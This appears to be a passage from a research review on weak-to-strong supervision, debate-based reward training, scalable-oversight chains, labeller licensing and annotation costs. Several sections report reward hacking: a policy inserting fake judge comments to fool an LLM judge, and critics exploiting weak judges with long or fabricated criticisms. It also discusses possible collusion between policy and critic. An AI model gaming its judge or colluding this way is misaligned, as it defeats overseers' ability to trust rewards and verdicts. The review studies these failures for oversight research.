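A developer cannot always tell from a supervisor's labels whether a student trained on them will outperform the supervisor. Li and Cai constructed two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 point higher than that supervisor's in one situation and 3 points lower in the other. A method that uses no correct labels has the same data in both situations, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time about whether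 the student outperforms the supervisor.

A limited number of correct labels can resolve this. With $m$ supervisors and $n$ correct labels, the expected loss from weighting the supervisors imperfectly is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, regardless of how many features the student has. In simulations, it took about 175 correct labels to decide correctly whether a student would improve on each of two unrelated supervisors, and 749 labels to do so for 256 unrelated supervisors.

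All of this evidence comes from mathematics and synthetic data. The theory assumes that the student's predictions depend linearly on the labels. This is true of a simple model trained on fixed features, but generally not of a language model whose internal features change during training.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) does allow the features to change. It studies reward learning in a small neural network that starts with a rough location for the relevant feature, an $s$-dimensional region of the $d$-dimensional input space. The network then learns the feature's exact direction from the weak supervisor's scores. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes about $s^{3/2}$ examples, regardless of $d$. If $s$ is 100 and $d$ is 10,000, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, compared with at least 10,000 for a learner that starts without the rough location.

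The proof also shows that the network can keep its other skills if they use enough of its neurons. But it does not guarantee that the student learns the feature more accurately than the supervisor's error allows. It does more to explain how weak labels can efficiently bring out existing knowledge than how a student can overcome its supervisor's mistakes.

### When the data or the preferences change

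Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on the kind of data it trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also tested reward models on preferences from other sources. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in their prompts, response styles and annotation rules. They trained a small supervisor on the original labels for half of one dataset, then used it to label the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. The supervisor was Llama 3.2 1B for a Llama student and Qwen3 1.7B for a Qwen student.

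Students' gains over their supervisors on the training dataset did not reliably carry over to other datasets. After ordinary weak-to-strong training on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the Qwen student was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more accurate on another harmlessness dataset, RAIL. When the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence term from the OpenAI study, it beat its supervisor on that dataset but scored 0.39 points lower than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

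On PKU-SafeRLHF itself, that student had a PGR of 1,537.5%. PGR can get this large when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, because it divides by the gap between them. For example, with a supervisor at 80.0%, a ceiling at 80.1% and a student at 81.5%, the PGR would be 1,500% for a gain of 1.5 points. When the supervisor and student have similar accuracy, the difference in points is more informative.

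Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels moves the student's internal features towards quirks of one dataset. They added a penalty for moving the student's internal representation of each response away from the original model's. This method scored best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it didn't always prevent the problem. A Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback and lost to it by 2.61 on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

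Some of these losses may come from differences between annotators rather than from a failure of weak-to-strong training. If the annotators for two datasets wanted different things, learning one group's preferences better can lower a student's score on the other's. The losses still matter to a developer who has weak labels for a few kinds of request and needs a reward model that works for every kind.

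A different problem arises when the data is unfamiliar to the supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak image classifier on ordinary pictures, then had it label corrupted pictures to train a stronger student. For 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption they tested, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. A radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine could face the same difficulty.

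Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one. The student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then trains on all the examples, while the method adjusts the weight given to each supervisor to fit the student's predictions. The researchers also tested RAVEN on preferences. Supervisors with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on helpfulness, labelled harmlessness pairs for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Across their preference tests, RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33%.

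RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without seeing any correct labels. Li and Cai proved that no method can do this reliably in every case, so RAVEN probably depends on the supervisors being right when they agree. Hossain and colleagues found that judges often share mistakes, and a shared mistake would end up in the student's first training labels.

### Adding a critic

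The stronger model might also make up for its supervisor's weakness by pointing out what the supervisor would otherwise miss. In debate, two models argue in front of a weaker judge, which weighs their arguments instead of having to find every flaw alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment didn't test whether the models' own answers improved.

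*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) tested whether a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could train a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge stayed unchanged throughout training. The policy wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and, under a different prompt, argued against each solution as a critic. The judge read both the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

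Without a critic, the policy soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked and then fell. With the critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

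The table shows peak accuracy on held-out problems and two ways of calculating the share of the gap recovered.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Gap recovered, starting from training with the judge alone | Gap recovered, starting from the judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 0% | 56% |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% | 45% | 76% |
| Known answers | 77.30% | 100% | 100% |

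The reported figure is 45%:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

It is not comparable with the PGR in the OpenAI study, which starts from the supervisor's own performance. The judge itself solved 66.70% of the held-out problems. Measured from that baseline, training with the judge alone recovered 56% of the gap, and adding the critic raised this to 76%. The policy began slightly below the judge's level, so even training with the judge alone helped it surpass the judge for a time.

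Peak accuracy rises by only about 2 points, and the ceiling comes from a single run. The stability is probably more valuable, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The experiments also suggest why policies learn to fool a judge so easily. A policy trained with an LLM judge earned almost as much reward on new problems as on its training problems, while a policy trained on known answers had a much larger gap. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. In Li and Cai's theory, these weaknesses would be errors that the student can represent very well.

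### A weaker judge and a longer debate

The DeepMind team also tested an even weaker supervisor by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy fooled this judge sooner. A critic again helped, and letting the policy reply to the criticism helped further. With both, the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as the one the standard judge produced with a critique alone. Preliminary tests showed no benefit from adding the reply for the standard judge.

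The content of these debates was less reassuring, because the critic often made up quotations or accused the policy of misreading the problem when the judge was weakened. The policy used capital letters and made accusations of its own in reply. The judge still seemed to focus more on the mathematics with the policy's reply than without it, but the researchers don't fully understand why the method works.

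In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues its case to the judge with no critic. They tested five pairs of strong debaters and weaker judges on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

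Three of the five pairs met both conditions, and they were the most capable ones. A companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), lists them as Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judged by the 35-billion-parameter one. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs, so a judge can be too weak to benefit from it. In those pairs, the judge also checked claims much less often once a critic had spoken.

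Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. This matches the DeepMind result for the standard judge. The weakened judge did gain from a rebuttal, but during training, when the policy and critic were both learning new ways to persuade it.

### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can also exploit a weak judge, because it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In the DeepMind team's early tests, the judge treated length as a sign of a strong argument, so the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate and the policy's accuracy collapsed.

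The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Even 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error to a judge that could not find it alone. Telling the critic to be honest was not a substitute for the limit. A critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, as did a critic without that instruction, because only attacks earned a reward.

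A concurrent experiment discussed in the DeepMind paper also trained a policy and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, but its result was less favourable. The policy's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems. The DeepMind researchers think this is why the other team artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used more capable models and harder problems, and its policy still had much to learn.

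Neither experiment isolates the cause of the different outcomes. Both show that a critic will exploit a weak judge unless something prevents it, and that the policy's answers can improve even when the critic's arguments are bad. The DeepMind team accepts this in principle, because developers would keep only the policy's first answer from the debate. It compares the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth.

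That comparison works only if the judge can recognise a good argument, and another DeepMind test casts some doubt on this. The researchers used known answers to train a critic that was stronger than the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's votes were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

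Debate also depends on the two sides competing. If the policy and critic already shared a hidden goal, they could cooperate to mislead the judge. The DeepMind team tested a mild form of misalignment by instructing the policy to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the policy reached about the same peak accuracy as without it. But an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model learned in training.

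### Overseeing in several steps

A developer could use a chain of models instead of having a weak model oversee a much stronger one directly. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues used their Elo ratings to estimate when a chain should help.

Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable model, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's game rating in either role. If the model being overseen is 800 points ahead of the trusted overseer in general ability, it is 400 points ahead in the game, so direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time.

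With one model halfway between the overseer and the model it oversees, each of the two steps succeeds 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 33%. With eight steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but the whole chain only 27%. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but there are more of them and every one has to succeed. If the game gives the overseer no advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't help at all.

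The researchers used the ratings from their experiments to estimate the chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general ability. With the best number of steps for each, it was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

These are rough estimates from simple games. They treat each step as independent, although a model that slipped past one overseer could undermine every later step. They also leave out any improvement from training the overseers for the task, which can matter a lot for small judges.

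Burns and colleagues trained models in a chain of this kind. The smallest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for a third, which labelled data for the largest. In chess, this recovered more of the gap than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. In preliminary tests, it brought only small gains in text classification and none in reward modelling.

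## Can researchers outside the large labs do without frontier models as labellers?

Researchers outside the large labs can usually do without frontier models for ranking responses, since open-weight judges did almost as well as GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 comparison. There is much less evidence for critiques, edits and safety data, because hardly anyone has trained policies that differ only in whether the labeller was a frontier or an open-weight model.

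Researchers who pay to use a frontier model as a labeller depend on the provider's prices, its rules about what customers may train, and its willingness to keep offering the same model, so label quality is only part of the decision. The provider may also have better models that it doesn't offer to anyone.

### What the terms allow

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids business and API customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer version effective 1 January 2026. The restriction was still in place in November, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). OpenAI's *Education terms* contain a similar ban. Its *Service terms* (2026), which override the services agreement where they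 conflict, add no rule about training on outputs.

The 2025 agreement makes two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. They may also use outputs to train models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute or sell those models.

Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, forbid customers to use its services "to train competing AI models" without its express approval, and its *K12 terms* for schools repeat the clause. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* prohibits using the services to "train or develop AI models without our written permission", but then allows customers to train models that don't compete with its own, such as tools for summarising text or sorting content. The prohibited uses include general-purpose chatbots, models for open-ended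 writing, and "using Outputs as training targets for models". Read literally, that last item would rule out many of the tools the page allows.

Anthropic gives commercial and safety reasons for the policy. It doesn't want customers to use its investment to build rivals. It also argues that models trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and that it can't monitor how people use those models.

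Neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's help page exempts academic research. Whether a research project is allowed therefore depends largely on the meaning of "compete", which OpenAI's agreement doesn't define. Suppose a doctoral student has an OpenAI model rank 50,000 pairs of responses, then uses DPO to train a small chat model. The rankings are outputs, even though the student's model isn't trained on any text written by OpenAI's model. The student's model is unlikely to take customers from ChatGPT, but it is also a chatbot, so it's unclear whether it competes.

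If the student trains a reward model on the same rankings, the exception for classifiers might apply, since a reward model scores text instead of writing it. But it would no longer apply once the student published the reward model for others to check. Using the OpenAI model only to grade the finished chat model is probably safer, because the student doesn't train anything on the grades, although the word "develop" might be broad enough to cover grading.

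OpenAI can suspend the access of a customer that breaks the rule. The customer could also be liable for indirect losses, because the usual protection against such claims doesn't cover a breach of this clause. The agreement generally limits total liability to the previous year's fees, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

Researchers can also use frontier labels that someone else has already published. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that customers own their outputs and can release them under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restriction doesn't stop people who download them from training any model they like. The 2025 agreement lends this some support, because it defines "Output" as what the service returns for a customer's own input. Still, this is a blogger's reading, not legal advice. Anthropic's clause is harder to get around,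 since it also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model.

Open-weight licences are looser, but they vary. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but any such model they distribute must have a name that begins with "Llama". The Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-120b use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no rule about outputs.

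### The distillation dispute

Training one model on another's outputs, often called distillation, has become a source of conflict between the United States and China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use.

In one of its examples, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. The responses were refined and scored before being used to train smaller Qwen models.

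In July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is common in other countries too.

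Some of this work closely resembles ordinary alignment research. The Allen Institute for AI also used GPT-4o's scores to build training data for Tülu 3. An AI company can see that a customer is sending hundreds of thousands of similar requests, but may not know whether the customer is a rival or a university. If companies respond to the dispute by limiting bulk requests, they could also block academic labelling.

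The dispute also affects how good open-weight labellers will be. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, an effective crackdown would slow improvements in many open-weight models that outside researchers use. Researchers who had switched to those models from American companies' services would still depend on those companies indirectly.

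### Models that change or never go on sale

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets it update its services periodically. If an update makes them materially less capable, OpenAI has to notify its customers, who then have five business days to decide whether to end the contract. The agreement gives customers no right to keep using the old model. Price changes take effect 14 days after OpenAI posts them.

Such changes pose little risk to a researcher who buys all the labels for a fixed dataset in one week. The risk is greater when a judge gives the reward throughout training. Suppose a lab spends three months comparing five ways to prevent reward hacking, and the provider updates the judge after the lab has tested the third. Any difference between the first three results and the last two could come from the judge. Even an update that left the judge's accuracy unchanged could affect the results, because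 policies trained with judges of almost the same accuracy have had opposite outcomes.

A company can also withhold its best models. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to do it safely.

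Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. The delay doesn't affect the models already on sale, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). So outside researchers keep their current labellers, but Anthropic's own researchers may be able to use better ones while the release pause lasts.

If labs hold models back from release, open-weight models could also appear to be catching up while the real gap widens, because Epoch AI bases its estimate of a four-month average lag only on models it can test.

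The four-month lag of open-weight models behind the frontier models on the market is short by research standards, though. Most of the ranking experiments with open-weight judges used models from 2024, so their results are out of date by much more than four months.

Amodei supports giving some outsiders access to unreleased models. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They may be able to study how an internal model behaves, but the arrangement doesn't give other researchers a labeller.

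### What the labels cost

Annotating the Tülu 3 preference data with GPT-4o cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 3.7 cents per prompt, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt on four qualities, so each of the 4.3 million ratings cost about a quarter of a cent.

With an open-weight model on a rented server, the cost depends on the rent and the speed:

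$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of prompts}}{\text{prompts per hour}} \times \text{rent per hour}$$

Suppose a server with eight data-centre processors rents for $20 an hour. For $10,000, a lab could run it for 500 hours, so the server would be cheaper than GPT-4o if it processed at least 542 prompts an hour, or one every 6.6 seconds. The table shows the cost of processing all 271,000 prompts at several speeds, with rent at $20 and $40 an hour. These rents and speeds are illustrative.

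| Prompts per hour | Hours needed | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 542 | $10,840 | $21,680 |
| 2,000 | 136 | $2,710 | $5,420 |
| 10,000 | 27 | $542 | $1,084 |

A server can process many requests at once, so a medium-sized model that gives short ratings should easily beat the break-even speed, but a very large model may not. Qwen3-235B needed four server nodes when the Apertus team tested it as a judge. At $20 per node, it would have to process 2,168 prompts an hour to match GPT-4o's cost.

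Reasoning before each verdict also adds to the cost, because it can make a judge write more than 20 times as much text. A laptop is too slow for this job. Judging each of the 271,000 prompts once would take a year at the median of 117 seconds that Subramanian measured for a small reasoning judge.

The saving may be smaller than it appears from the table. The $10,000 bill is from 2024, and a paid model as good as GPT-4o may cost less now. Even in 2024, the much cheaper GPT-4o mini did nearly as well. A lab that hosts its own model also has to pay someone to set it up, and for a one-off job, a few weeks of an engineer's time could cost more than the labels.

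Hosting a judge makes more sense when it scores responses throughout training. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 responses per step needs 256,000 judgements. Comparing four judges with three runs each would take about 3 million, which would cost roughly $7,000 at the Tülu 3 price per rating, or about $70,000 if each judge checks ten rubric criteria separately for each response. For a fixed dataset, a lab may not need a ranker at all, since delta learning ranks responses by the size of the model that wrote them.

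### People label a core, models label the rest

A lab can also use human labels to guide models that label far more data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this at the company Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used 26 million of them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, human annotators checked a core set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult frontier models but had to make the final judgement themselves.

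Language models then labelled many more pairs over eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. Wherever it made a mistake or was unsure, the team looked for similar unlabelled pairs. The number of new pairs it retrieved for each tested pair was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

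where $p$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the correct choice, and the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the reward model got wrong led to eight new ones, while a pair it got right with 90% confidence led to one. The labelling effort therefore went mostly to the kinds of pair that the reward model found hardest.

A group of strong language models labelled the new pairs, using similar pairs that people had already labelled as examples in the prompt. Each model voted several times, and the team combined the votes across models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. This stage produced about a million pairs.

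The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and used no further human labels. The team kept a pair's existing label if the best reward model from the first stage predicted the same label with high confidence. They decided what to do with the rest partly by using checks from language models and from a second reward model, which was trained only on human-verified data.

The table shows the accuracy of some of these reward models and of earlier judges. The last column is an average over seven benchmarks, including the three shown.

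| Judge | Human preferences (PPE) | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.7 | 59.8 | 64.9 | 70.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 67.3 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 64.2 | 70.2 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 65.3 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7B | 67.6 | 72.9 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 70.6 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

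The smallest model matched GPT-4o on average, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM, an earlier open reward model about 40 times its size. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the process, they found that the human labels, the human examples in the prompts and the annotation protocol all mattered, so the large number of pairs alone doesn't explain the result.

Newer judges, including the small Qwen3.5-4B when it reasons first, have since outscored these models on JudgeBench. A high score on one benchmark may not predict a high score on another. Liu and colleagues found that raising a score on the original RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 didn't reliably improve results elsewhere.

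The project used strong models to label pairs, and its human annotators could consult them. Its public data probably also included labels from closed models, as the popular UltraFeedback dataset does. A university lab can use the finished reward models without paying for that work, but building its own in the same way would take trained annotators and millions of model labels.

### Replication and relevance

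With an open-weight labeller, other researchers can download the same model, give it the same prompt and check whether it chooses the same responses. If the dataset is fixed, a team that used a closed labeller can offer much of the same benefit by publishing its labels. But published labels don't help others repeat an experiment with a live judge, because the policy writes new responses in each run and the judge has to score them.

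Open weights also allow experiments that need access to a labeller's internal workings, such as Mukherjee and Sitaram's study of judges' activations. Paid services don't normally provide this access.

The main argument against relying on open-weight labellers is that results obtained with them may not apply to frontier training. Large labs train more capable policies, often with labellers and data that outsiders can't use.

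Some results do change with the capability of the models. A team that could test only the weaker pairs of models in the study by Elasky and colleagues would have concluded that debate doesn't work, and one with only the small models from the Constitutional AI experiments would have overestimated the value of critiques.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing open-weight labellers of different sizes. A trend across sizes, like the one Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for over-optimisation, is better evidence about frontier models than a single result. The trend may not hold beyond the tested range, so checking a sample against a frontier model is still worthwhile. At the Tülu 3 price, having GPT-4o label 2,000 prompts would cost about $74.

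### A different dependence

Researchers who switch to open-weight labellers still rely on a small number of companies. Many of the recent experiments use Alibaba's Qwen models, sometimes as policy, labeller and gold judge at once. Others use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Commercial developers are in a similar position. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American companies now build products on Chinese open models.

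A company that releases open-weight models has less power over researchers who already use them. It can stop releasing new models or choose a stricter licence for the next version, but it can't remove the copies that people have downloaded. A lab could finish a five-year project with the same labeller even if the company closed down, although that labeller would fall further behind the frontier every year.

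Relying on a few open models also makes different studies more likely to share the same errors. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Since reward models inherit biases from their base models, agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Using labellers from several model families would make such errors easier to notice, and a lab that hosts its own models can add more families without signing another contract.
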